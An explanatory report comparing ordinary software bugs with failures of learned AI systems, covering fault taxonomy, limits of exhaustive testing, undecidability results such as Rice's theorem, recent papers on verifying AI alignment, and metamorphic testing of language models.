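# Software Bugs and AI Failures: Whether They Differ in Kind, and What the Limits of Testing Mean for Both

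## Two claims about bugs, and the terms they depend on

A software bug is a mistake in a program that can make it do the wrong thing. Programmers look for bugs mainly by testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the output. Almost every program has too many possible inputs to test them all, so nearly all software reaches its users with some bugs still in it. In the past fifteen years or so, engineers have also built many systems, such as chatbots and image recognisers, by fitting them to large collections of examples instead of writing out their behaviour as instructions. These systems also go wrong, as when a chatbot invents a quotation or a car's vision software misreads a road sign.

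People disagree about whether such failures belong with ordinary bugs. Some make the continuity claim, that all software has bugs, that nobody will ever remove them all, and that AI failures are therefore nothing new. Others make the difference claim, that what people rightly expect of ordinary software is false of AI. The disagreement matters in practice because it bears on which of engineers' methods for making software dependable will also work on AI.

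### The case for continuity

In a post from about 2017 or 2018 for Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, the author put the continuity claim bluntly: AI is algorithms, people conceive and implement algorithms, and errors are "an inescapable component of computing". The American cybersecurity agency CISA has taken a similar line. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the agency, Lai and Spring called AI "a type of software system" and concluded that its makers should start from established practices for designing, testing and maintaining software. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa applied the idea to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They argued, as quoted by ExecutiveGov, that evaluators who treat AI testing as part of software testing can build on decades of earlier work.

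Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) also hold, in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, that the general principles for dependable systems apply to AI as they do to traditional software. They want engineers to concentrate on using AI safely inside a larger system, and think the field has wrongly shifted towards trying to make the AI itself safe.

All of this could be true even if a chatbot fails differently from a payroll program. Lai and Spring think that inputs crafted to make an image classifier give the wrong label are conceptually similar to the usual failures to check inputs, but they grant that the two are "practically different". The main example in the *Communications* post also doesn't fit its argument neatly. Russian shows who does what to whom more by word endings than by word order. Google Translate at the time gave "Alex loves Natasha" both for a Russian sentence with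 that meaning and for one with the endings changed so that Natasha loves Alex. The author counted this as an ordinary software error, but it is an unusual one. The system relied on word order because of the statistics of its training examples, and a programmer need not have written any code telling it to ignore endings.

### The case for difference

Boyd Kane stated the difference claim most clearly in a 2025 essay for non-technical readers, *Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI*. He uses "AI" to mean the large language models of that year, which produce the text in products such as ChatGPT. He thinks the software industry has taught the public that bugs can do great harm and that engineers can fix them with enough time and money. He thinks the second belief misleads people when they apply it to AI, and he sets out five contrasts between regular software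 and AI.

Kane begins by saying that bugs in ordinary software come from mistakes in the code. Hundreds of thousands of lines of code might take up only 50 megabytes. He traces most bad behaviour in a language model to its training data, and usually to the combined effect of a large share of that data rather than to a single bad item. FineWeb, a popular training dataset, holds about 11.25 trillion words. Reading it at 250 words a minute without a break would take more than 85,000 years, so no developer has read everything the model learned from.

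That affects whether analysis finds the cause. A programmer can read the code and step through the events that led to a mistake. Kane argues that nobody can do this for a model, so researchers guess which data mattered and retrain with more or different data. He also writes that a bug stays fixed once a programmer has fixed it, whereas a retrained model may behave well on every prompt (the text a user types in) that its developers tried and misbehave on one they did not.

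Kane is more careful about whether runs repeat. He concedes that, strictly speaking, a model given exactly the same prompt will give the same response. In practice, an added question mark can change the answer, and companies deliberately add variation. The last question is whether a system can be made to meet a specification, which is a statement of what it should do. A team can agree on one for an ordinary program and write code to match. Kane says that AI companies can train for narrow goals they know how to test, but that they cannot guarantee a model never advises a crime, and that users keep finding abilities in released models that the developers did not know about.

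The essay's account of ordinary software is its weaker half, as Kane partly admits. He calls his statements about it sweeping, and says in a note that they don't hold for distributed systems (programs spread over several machines), parallel code (parts of a program running at the same time) or complex interactions between software and human processes. These exceptions cover much of the software behind banks, telephone networks and large websites.

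Programmers questioned the same point when they discussed the essay in a Hacker News thread that frontpage copied. Some had watched colleagues make code worse by trying to fix it. Others said old programs are reliable because people throw the bad ones away. Kane accepted that explanation and said he had meant only that code in use for twenty years has fewer bugs than code in use for twenty minutes.

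A more radical version of the difference claim is that AI is not software at all. The argument is that depending on a computer does not make something software. Wedding photographs and video meetings also depend on computers, and nobody calls a dull meeting a software fault. A model is a huge set of numbers that no human chose. Nobody listed its features beforehand, and developers who dislike its behaviour train it further or reword the prompt rather than edit source code.

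Critics of this argument reply that a computer producing an answer from a model is executing code at every step. Software has always contained data as well as instructions, some software is designed to give random outputs, and other programs generate much of the software in use. An engineer could even write a model's numbers into a program as constants. The critics are right that the word "software" covers models, but that does little to explain why a model behaves as it does, just as knowing that the human body runs on chemistry does little to explain why a person changed jobs.

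This report uses two terms to avoid the dispute over the word. A *written program* is software that follows code that a person or a tool wrote. A *learned system* is software whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers, called weights, that a training procedure fitted to data.

### Fault, error and failure

People use "bug" for the mistake in the code, the wrong value inside the machine and the wrong result on the screen. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates these, with definitions that apply to anything from a single circuit to a network with human operators. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state, whether or not users can perceive it, that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause"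 of an error.

A small example shows the chain. A cinema charges 12 pounds a ticket, or 8 pounds for customers aged 65 and over, and lets anyone with a voucher in free. A programmer writes:

```
def ticket_price(age, has_voucher):
    price = 12
    if age > 65:
        price = 8
    if has_voucher:
        price = 0
    return price
```

The fault is the sign `>` where the cinema's rule needs `>=`. It has no effect for a customer aged 30 or 80, and Avižienis and colleagues would then call it dormant. When a customer is exactly 65, the fault becomes active. The comparison comes out false, and `price` keeps the value 12 when it should hold 8. That wrong value is the error. If the function returns it and the till charges 12 pounds, the result is a failure. But if the customer has a voucher, the next lines replace the 12 with 0, the customer gets in free as the rule requires, and nobody outside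 the program can tell that the value was wrong.

A tester who sees only outputs can therefore observe failures but not the faults that cause them, and a fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure. Avižienis and colleagues write that most of the faults left in large and complex software are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which engineers struggle to reproduce. They add that faults are unavoidable and that systems are therefore never totally reliable or safe. This is the most careful form of the continuity claim, and it counts against any version of the difference claim that assumes ordinary bugs are easy to locate.

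The definitions can also apply to learned systems, since none of them mentions code. They define failure by the system's purpose, which may differ from the written specification. A program can meet its specification and still fail its users because the specification was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues accept that this can make failures "subjective and disputable".

### Writing a program and training a model

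The programmer at the cinema started from a rule and wrote it as code, which another program translated into instructions for the machine. The programmer could state the purpose of each line. Whoever finds the fault can fix it by adding one character. This corrects the price for customers aged 65 without changing it for any other age.

Now suppose that the cinema has lost its rule and kept only its sales records. Leaving vouchers aside, an engineer could fit a formula to the records:

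p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × age + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that a customer qualifies for the lower price, and the till charges 8 pounds whenever p is above one half. The engineer chooses the shape of the formula but not the two weights, w and b. Those start at arbitrary values. A training program takes a record, computes p, and measures how bad the estimate was with a number called the loss, L: −log p if the customer in the record paid the lower price, and −log(1 − p) if not. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

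w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

The same goes for b, with η (eta) as the step size. After thousands of repetitions, the formula reproduces most of the records.

Suppose the records include hardly any customers near 65, and training stops at w = 0.5 and b = −32.75. Then p passes one half at an age of 65.5. A customer of 65 gets a p of about 0.44 and pays 12 pounds, the same failure that the written program produced. The fault is harder to identify. One engineer might blame the value of b, another the thin records, and a third the decision to fit a formula at all, and the definition of a fault as an "adjudged" cause allows any of these. The repair is still easy, because changing b to −32.25 moves the boundary to 64.5, which gives every whole age the right price. A system that learned from data can therefore still be repairable by hand.

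Training a large language model follows the same steps, but the model's size makes a difference, because it has billions of weights. The developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The loss is −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly at the same time. The FineWeb dataset alone supplies about 15 trillion tokens. Developers usually go on to train the model on examples of good answers. Many also use a reward model, a second network fitted to people's judgements of answers, and adjust the weights towards answers that it scores highly. Nobody writes down, at any stage, what the model should do with a particular question. No single weight stands for the age of 65 either. Each weight helps compute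 the answers to a vast range of prompts, so a change that fixes one answer can spoil others.

A product such as a chatbot contains both written code and trained weights. The written code handles logins, stores conversations, splits the user's text into tokens, carries out the multiplications that turn weights into probabilities, and often filters the result. If the chatbot shows one customer another customer's messages, the fault is probably in the written code, where engineers can look for it as they would any other bug. If it invents a court case, the fault is more likely in the weights. In *If your AI is so great at coding*, Romer took a bug at OpenAI as a sign that AI would bring the same vulnerabilities and after-the-fact patches as earlier software. The bug is fair evidence about the written code of AI companies, but hardly any evidence about their models.

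Lai and Spring make better use of this mixture of model and ordinary software by arguing that protecting the model alone is not enough. An attacker who wants to change the model's output can craft a misleading input, but can also get the same result by breaking into the software around the model. A single failure can also involve both parts. For example, a mistake in the code that prepares the training data may leave the finished product with faults only in its weights.

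### Three meanings of "differ in kind"

People who argue over whether AI failures differ in kind from bugs often mean different things by "differ in kind", and an argument that supports the claim in one sense can fail to support it in another.

They may mean a **different cause**. The cinema's programmer typed the wrong sign, whereas nobody typed −32.75. In this sense, the difference claim is close to plainly true of learned systems, and defenders of continuity can accept this without giving up anything they care about.

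They may mean a **different response to the same engineering methods**. To check for this, one applies a method that works on written programs, such as testing, code review, repair or proof, to a learned system. The result can depend on the method. A test with a customer of 65 exposes the failure equally well in both versions of the ticket desk. Someone reading the source sees the wrong sign at once, but someone reading the two weights has to calculate before seeing anything wrong. With a few billion weights, reading them would reveal little. Most of Kane's contrasts belong here, and some may turn out to be differences of degree, because a method can work less well on learned systems without failing completely.

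Or they may mean a **different limit in principle**: engineers could in theory have some assurance about a written program that they could never have about a learned system, however good their tools became. This is the strongest meaning and needs the strongest evidence. NIST, the American standards institute, has reported a mathematical argument of this type, that some prompt will always be able to defeat an AI system's defences, whatever they are. Kane comes close to this claim when he writes that developers can show a model to be safe on a particular set of tests but can never rule out dangerous behaviour on every possible prompt. But testing has the same limit for nearly every written program. To establish a difference in principle, one would have to show that some other method can provide the assurance that testing cannot for written programs, and that no method can do so for learned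 systems.

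## Why no test suite can cover every input

*Exhaustive testing* means running a system on every possible input and checking every output. The work grows with the number of inputs, which quickly becomes unmanageable.

### How quickly the count grows

The cinema's ticket function takes an age and a yes-or-no answer about a voucher. Ages from 0 to 120 give 242 combinations. A computer can run them all in an instant, and anyone who compares the results with the cinema's rule will find the fault at 65.

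Many useful functions take a single 32-bit number. Each bit is 0 or 1, so there are 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, which is few enough to test them all. In *There's Only Four Billion Floats*, Dawson (2014) advised programmers to do this for functions that take a float, the 32-bit format for numbers with a fractional part. He said a full run takes about ninety seconds. He had come across a blog post in which very fast rounding functions were presented as correct. The one for rounding up gave wrong answers for many numbers, including 1.

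Testing every input becomes impractical when a function takes two 32-bit numbers instead of one. There are 2^64 possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025), a study of functions in the programming language Julia, likewise treats functions of one 32-bit number as fully testable and functions of two as impractical to test fully. A single 64-bit number has about as many possible values as a pair of 32-bit numbers, and a pair of 64-bit numbers has about 10^38. The study allows for exceptions, because some functions give a useful result only over a narrow range of inputs, and testers who know that range can skip the rest.

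In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970; quoted in *Classic Book Review*), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications. Computers were much slower then, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion per second, it would take about 208 days, and a few hundred machines together could finish in a day. Faster hardware has therefore made his example feasible, but each extra bit of input doubles the work, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand.

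Dijkstra also pointed out that the circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life. But nobody knows beforehand which ones, so a programmer who writes x × y is relying on the circuit to get all of them right.

### Memory, timing and paths

In these examples the output depends only on the current input. Most programs also store data from earlier inputs, which can affect later outputs. Suppose the cinema's till keeps running totals, and a fault appears only after one particular sequence of ten customers. With 242 kinds of customer, there are 242^10 possible sequences, or about 7 × 10^23. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 22 million years.

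Timing adds more possibilities. Suppose two cinema tills share one record of free seats, and each runs as a thread, a sequence of instructions that the computer carries out alongside others. If both tills check the record before either updates it, they can both sell the last seat, which wouldn't happen if one finished before the other began. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two threads of 50 steps each in about 10^29. Testers usually don't control the order, so a thousand runs of the same test may all happen to use a harmless order.

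Testers sometimes count paths, the different routes a run can take through the code's branches, instead of inputs. The ticket function has two `if` lines and so four paths. Testing customers aged 30 and 80, each with and without a voucher, covers all four paths and gives the right price every time, but misses the fault at age 65. Larger programs also have too many paths to test. A loop that makes one yes-or-no choice per round has 2^100 paths, about 10^30, after 100 rounds.

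The same arithmetic applies to learned systems. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is about as small as a recognisable picture gets. Each of its 784 pixels can take 256 shades, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possibilities. Physicists estimate that the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. Chatbots accept prompts much longer than 100 tokens, and if a chatbot picks among likely tokens at random, the random numbers are also an input.

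Most of these images look like static, and most of the prompts are gibberish, but excluding them leaves too many inputs to test. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^100 possible 100-token prompts.

Ordinary software has this problem too. A ten-line program that turns a 28 by 28 image into its negative also accepts 10^1888 images. Few engineers would worry about it, because the code applies the same rule to each pixel separately. Once they have confirmed this by reading the code, they need to check only 256 shades. An image recogniser's answer depends on all the pixels together, so checking each shade is not enough.

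### The exceptions to Dijkstra's remark

Dijkstra famously wrote in the *Notes* that programmers can use testing to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". *Edsger W. Dijkstra*, an online collection of his sayings, traces a shorter version to a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969. The collection also includes his less familiar argument from the *Notes* that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, so "our only hope lies in not regarding the mechanism as a black box".

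Dijkstra knew he was exaggerating when he said that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, lists three exceptions that Dijkstra discussed in the same essay. If a function has finitely many inputs, a tester may be able to try them all. If it has infinitely many, a tester may still be able to try all the ones that matter. Wayne's example is a function tested on every date within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million dates. He adds that this may not be good enough for security, since a date outside the range could make the program overflow its memory even if no ordinary user would enter it.

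The remaining exception is that tests can complete a proof. The ticket function is written in Python, which sets no fixed upper limit on whole numbers, so in principle it has infinitely many inputs. But the code uses the age only once, to compare it with 65. For customers with the same voucher status, all ages below 65 must therefore give the same result, as must all ages above 65. Six tests, at ages 64, 65 and 66 with and without a voucher, are enough to show what the function does for every whole-number age.

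The formula the engineer fitted to the cinema's sales records allows something similar. Its weight w is positive, so p rises with age, and the price can switch only once, from 12 pounds to 8. Tests at 64 and 65 show whether it switches in the right place. A learned system is therefore not always a black box in Dijkstra's sense. But engineers rarely know of a regularity in a large system's weights that would let a few tests stand for all the others.

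### Why a complete run is not a proof

Even testing every input may not show that a program is correct. In *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness*, Regehr wrote a C function that should return whatever whole number from −5 to 5 it was given. He left the function's body empty, but it still returned the right answer for all eleven numbers when he ran it.

Next he told the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, to optimise the code. The same test now gave 1,322,972,520 for −5 and 17 for 5. The rules of C do not define what happens when a program uses a result that a function never returned, so the unoptimised version had given the right answers by luck.

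The complete run did not show that the C code was correct. It did not show that the first translation was correct either, because, as Regehr points out, machine code can pass every test by relying on a fault in the operating system or the processor. To test the whole computer, a tester would have to try every input in every state that the hardware and operating system could be in, and a stray alpha particle could still make a later run fail. Regehr's underlying point is that a test applies to a physical object, for which all guarantees are probabilistic, while a proof applies to a mathematical description.

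A commenter objected that checking every case can prove something, as long as the tests and the proof use the same specification and the same account of the machine. Regehr had suggested something similar. He thought someone could turn a complete set of tests into a proof if they had a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. So the commenter is right about the logic, but a tester who only runs the program has not defined what the machine is supposed to do.

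For learned systems too, a complete test on one machine would not quite cover another. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 10^20, −10^20 and 1 in that order gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0. Different chips may split up long sums differently, so the same weights can produce slightly different probabilities on two machines. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may choose a different one on each machine.

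### Rice's theorem

The counting argument applies only to trying inputs one at a time. Mathematicians have also proved limits on every possible method of checking programs, including methods that read the code.

The starting point is the halting problem: given a program and an input, will the program eventually stop, or will it run for ever? Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose that someone had written one, called `halts`. A programmer could then write:

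```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

Here `p` is the text of a program, and `halts(p, p)` returns true if that program stops when given its own text as input. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns true and stops if `halts` returns false. Either way `halts` is wrong, so nobody can write a version of `halts` that is always right.

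A simple safety property runs into the same difficulty. Say that a program is safe if it never prints a certain forbidden string, whatever its input. Suppose that someone had a checker, `never_prints`, that took the text of any program and always gave the right answer. For any program P and input x, they could write a new program:

```
def Q():
    run P on x, and discard anything it prints
    print(FORBIDDEN)
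```

Q prints the string if and only if P stops on x, because Q prints it only after P finishes and discards P's output, which might contain the same string. Passing Q's text to `never_prints` would therefore show whether P stops on x, without running Q. This would work for every P and every x, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no such checker exists.

Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. Suppose a property depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it. Then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof is nearly the same. Suppose first that a program that does nothing but run for ever has the property, and choose a program B that lacks it. Let Q be a program that runs P on x without producing output and, if P stops,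 does exactly what B does. Q lacks the property exactly when P stops on x, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. If the endless program lacks the property, the same argument works with a B that has it. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the code itself. For example, a text editor can show whether a program is longer than 100 lines.

It is easier to establish that a program is unsafe than that it is safe. A patient tester could run the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. The tester will eventually see the forbidden string if the program can ever print it, but otherwise will carry on forever without finding out that the program is safe. This is close to a mathematical version of Dijkstra's remark.

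### Howden's result about test sets

William Howden called a set of tests reliable for a program if passing all of them guarantees that the program is correct on every input. In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (1976), he proved that no general procedure can produce a finite, reliable test set for every program.

For every program, there is a finite set of tests that it passes only if it is correct. If the program is faulty, one input on which it fails is enough, and if it is correct, any input will do. But choosing such a set requires already knowing whether the program is correct.

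A variation on the earlier trick shows why no procedure can get round this. For any P and x, write:

```
def R(n):
    run P on x for n steps
    return 1 if P has stopped by then, else 0
```

Suppose the specification requires R to return 0 for every whole number n. R always finishes, and it meets the specification only if P never stops on x. If P stops after eight trillion steps, R is right for every smaller n and wrong from then on, so a tester who tries the first trillion values finds no errors. If a procedure could supply a reliable test set for every R, a finite number of runs would show whether P ever stops, which would again solve the halting problem.

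### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out any single method that gives the right answer for every program, but they don't rule out proving that a particular program is free of bugs. We can tell without a universal checker that a program whose only line prints "hello" never prints "goodbye". Researchers have proved far more substantial programs correct against their specifications, including a compiler and the core of an operating system.

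Engineers can also settle for a checker that sometimes gives no answer, or one that rejects some good programs along with the bad. Many compilers are of the second kind. They refuse to translate code unless they can confirm that it never, for example, tries to divide a word by a number, so they reject a program containing such a line even if that line would never run.

Some short programs are still very hard to judge. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and print the forbidden string if they find one. Proving that this program never prints the string would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742. But few ordinary programs, such as payroll software, depend on an unsolved mathematical problem. Programmers usually have some reason to think that their code works, and a proof can often start from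 that reason.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it receives no new input, it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so in principle one can always find out which. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that this is of little use to an engineer. They are right about this, because even one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states.

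### Networks on their own and networks in a loop

A neural network by itself is much more limited than the programs in these proofs. It multiplies, adds and applies simple functions a fixed number of times, then stops. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. As Melo and colleagues note, anyone with a program that judges outputs could check the network's output for every input, so whether the network ever gives a bad output is decidable.

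It is also hopeless by that method, since L is 6,272 for the small greyscale image. The same paper mentions a less laborious approach, which is to go through regions of inputs instead of individual inputs. This is possible because many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and behave like a linear formula within each. A large network can still have an enormous number of regions.

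Written code can keep a model running with no guarantee that it will stop. A language model produces one token at a time and may never produce the token that marks the end of its answer, so developers cut it off after a set number of tokens. In an agent, written code calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output and feeds back the results. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024, preprint) describes how a model that always halts can in this way become part of a system that may never halt.

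If the agent can also write notes and read them later, with no limit on time or storage, it may be able to carry out any computation. A Turing machine, the imaginary computer in Turing's proof, has the same design, with a small fixed table of rules and an endless tape to write on. No general method can decide whether agents of this kind will ever print the forbidden string. If the number of steps and the size of each input are capped, the question becomes decidable again, though not quick to answer. All of this is equally true of programs written by people, because Rice's proof doesn't depend on whether a person or a training procedure produced the rules.

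### Recent claims that nobody can verify AI

Several recent papers nevertheless present results of this type as limits specific to AI. To judge these results, a reader has to ask whether each one applies to all AI systems at once or to a particular system.

In May 2025, Melo and colleagues published a proof in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model and a given criterion for judging outputs, whether the model's outputs always meet that criterion. This is Rice's theorem with "AI model" in place of "program", and they acknowledge in their preprint that they are restating established theorems.

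They stress that the result applies to arbitrary AI systems, and that engineers could still build particular systems in a way that makes a proof possible. One proposal is a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. This works for any model that halts, but the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

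Melo and colleagues overstate one point in the preprint when they write that settling whether a system halts also makes its other properties decidable. The program R is a counterexample because it finishes on every input, yet no general method can tell, for every P and x, whether R ever returns 1. Halting is enough only if the size of the input is also limited, as it is in their example of a network with fixed-length inputs.

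In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that the problem remains even for finite machines. AGI here means a system that can compute anything computable and can rewrite itself without limit. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita treats the structures as possible hardware configurations and infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed structure, though it might take an impossible amount of computation. A company releasing one system on known hardware faces only this narrower problem.

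Gumbau Mezquita shows that for some ways a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next rewrite will preserve a safety property. This follows from Rice's theorem. The paper then concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do, but the result doesn't imply this.

Suppose that each version of a program prints one number, that each rewrite adds one to it, and that the forbidden number is 10. A version that prints 9 is safe but the next version is not, so this kind of rewriting can make a safe program unsafe, as the theorem assumes. If the program starts at 11, however, its number only goes up, so it is easy to prove that it will never print 10, even though it never stops changing. The paper's proof rules out a single procedure that works for all self-modifying systems, but some of them can still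 be proved safe individually.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), also a preprint, makes the broadest claims and describes a computer check of its core theorems as still in progress. One claim is that verifying an AI system's safety is "coNP-complete". For problems in this class, anyone given a counterexample, such as an unsafe input, can confirm it quickly, but nobody knows a method that quickly rules out counterexamples in every case. Such problems are decidable, so the result is about how much computation verification takes. It concerns the worst cases in a broad family of systems, and a particular system might be much easier to check.

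Yao also claims that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems. Roughly, this means that a system picked at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being safe. Developers don't pick systems at random, so the claim doesn't show that they can't build a safe one. The numbers a computer can store also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet programmers use only those numbers.

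The paper opens with a less technical argument. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task. But to teach a system a safety rule, Yao argues, they would need examples that cover the rule completely, and to produce those examples they would need the list. The cinema's formula is a counterexample to the claim that the examples must be complete. If the sales records had included enough customers aged 64 and 65, training could have put the boundary between those ages, and the formula would then have given the right price at every age, including ages missing from the records. Incomplete examples therefore don't show whether a language model will extend a safety rule correctly to prompts that weren't in its training data.

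## How a tester decides that an output is wrong

The tester at the cinema could compare every price with the cinema's rule. Running a program shows only what it does, so a tester without such a rule needs another way to know what it should have done. Software engineers call any means of deciding whether an output is right a *test oracle*. It may be a formula, a list of known answers, a second program, or a person who judges the output.

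Testers often have no good oracle. In her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in theory but is too hard to use in practice. Some of these programs produce more output than anyone could check. Others are written to find answers that nobody knows. For example, an engineer who simulates a new bridge to find out how far it will sway in a storm has no list of correct results to compare with the program's. Engineers now call the lack of a usable oracle the *oracle problem*.

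### From sorting a list to giving advice

Sorting has an exact specification. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing as many times as it did there. A short program can check both conditions for any list. A tester who forgot the second condition would accept a function that always returned an empty list.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) discusses a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. "Shortest" is as exact a requirement as "sorted", though much harder to check. The tester can easily confirm that every road on the proposed route exists, but would more or less have to solve the problem again to confirm that no other route is shorter.

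People mostly agree on which photographs show a cat, though nobody can define a cat in terms of pixel values. They agree less about which advice is good. If a user asks a chatbot how to tell their landlord that they are moving out, many different answers would be acceptable, and sensible people would rank them differently.

Written programs can lack exact specifications too. Programmers write the code that places town names on a map, but no exact rule defines a readable map. Even the cinema's rule, which gives the lower price to customers "aged 65 and over", has a gap. If a customer buys a ticket on Monday for a film on Friday and turns 65 on Wednesday, the rule doesn't specify which day counts, so two careful programmers could write code that charges different prices.

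The oracle problem therefore comes from the task, not from how engineers built the system. It still affects learned systems more in practice, because engineers tend to use training for tasks whose rules they can't write down. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that the problem has grown with ready-made language models. Teams that trained their own models had to collect examples with correct answers, and could use some of them for testing. A team that uses a ready-made model doesn't need such examples to build its product, so it usually has none for testing.

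### Comparing one answer with another

A tester with no oracle can ask someone else to write a second program for the same task, run both on a million inputs, and look only at the cases where they disagree. Weyuker called the second program a pseudo-oracle. Agreement doesn't show that either program is right, because two programmers who both misread a discount for "65 and over" as "over 65" will both overcharge 65-year-olds. Testers can compare two language models in the same way, but models that learned from many of the same web pages may share mistakes. When two answers differ in wording, someone also has to decide whether they differ in meaning.

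Chen and colleagues proposed a method that needs only one program. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program again, and compares the two results. They called this *metamorphic testing*. If f(x) is the program's output for input x, the tester relies on a rule of the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If two inputs are related in one way, their outputs must be related in another. For example, if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance a route finder gives from A to B must equal the one it gives from B to A. The tester can check this without knowing either distance beforehand.

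Simultaneous equations make a good worked example. Suppose that a routine solves two equations by dividing the first by its coefficient of x, then subtracting a multiple of the result from the second. The programmer forgot that this coefficient can be zero in a perfectly good pair of equations, and wrote code that reports "no solution" whenever that happens. A tester enters:

```
1x + 1y = 5
0x + 2y = 4
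```

The routine returns x = 3 and y = 2, which is right. The tester then enters the same equations in the opposite order. The first coefficient is now zero, and the routine reports that there is no solution. The order of the equations can't affect their solution, so at least one of the two outputs must be wrong.

Chen and colleagues use a larger example of the same kind, with a fault in the step that chooses which equation to work from. They point out that a tester who only substituted the first answer back into the equations might miss the fault, because that answer was correct. They wanted to make more use of tests that pass. In another example, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly finds 25 in sixth place. But the code skips an entry whenever it moves to the right half of the list. Searching for 18 and 40, the neighbours of 25, exposes the fault because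 the program reports that both are missing.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni applied the method to language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The relation they checked was that rewording the input without changing its meaning should leave the answer the same. In one case, GPT-4 had to judge whether a sentence about a man playing showed that he was performing. It answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" (it follows) for the paraphrase. "Neutral" was correct, since he could have been playing at home, but the test exposed the inconsistency without anyone having to work that out.

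The team ran about 560,000 such tests with 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken. On average, the models' outputs broke the relation in 18% of the tests.

Metamorphic testing can't catch a system that is consistently wrong. A model that answered "neutral" to everything would pass every paraphrase test, and an equation solver that always returned zeros would pass the test that swaps the order of the equations. The main difference between the two examples is that a tester can be sure the order of equations doesn't matter, because that is a mathematical fact, but has to judge whether a paraphrase has the same meaning, and will sometimes be mistaken. Testers of a hand-written grammar checker would have to make the same kind of judgement.

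### People and models as graders

Developers often rely on graders to test open-ended answers. A human grader may score an answer against a list of points it should contain, or pick the better of two answers. People are slow and expensive, so developers also have language models grade answers in the same ways. Either kind of grader can miss an error by passing a wrong output, or raise a false alarm by failing an acceptable one. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* takes these two kinds of mistake from decision theory.

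Cho's team used a language model called BERT to score how similar two answers were, which made BERT part of the oracle. They examined 937 of the reported violations by hand, and only about 62% were real, according to Terragni. *LLMORPH* (2026), a short paper on the team's testing tool, gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Some false alarms came from the similarity score and others from the changed inputs, as when a deliberate misspelling turned one word into another.

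The models that developers now use as graders are much newer and more complex than BERT, and may do better than these figures. The figures also exclude missed violations, because people checked only the reported violations by hand, not the outputs that passed.

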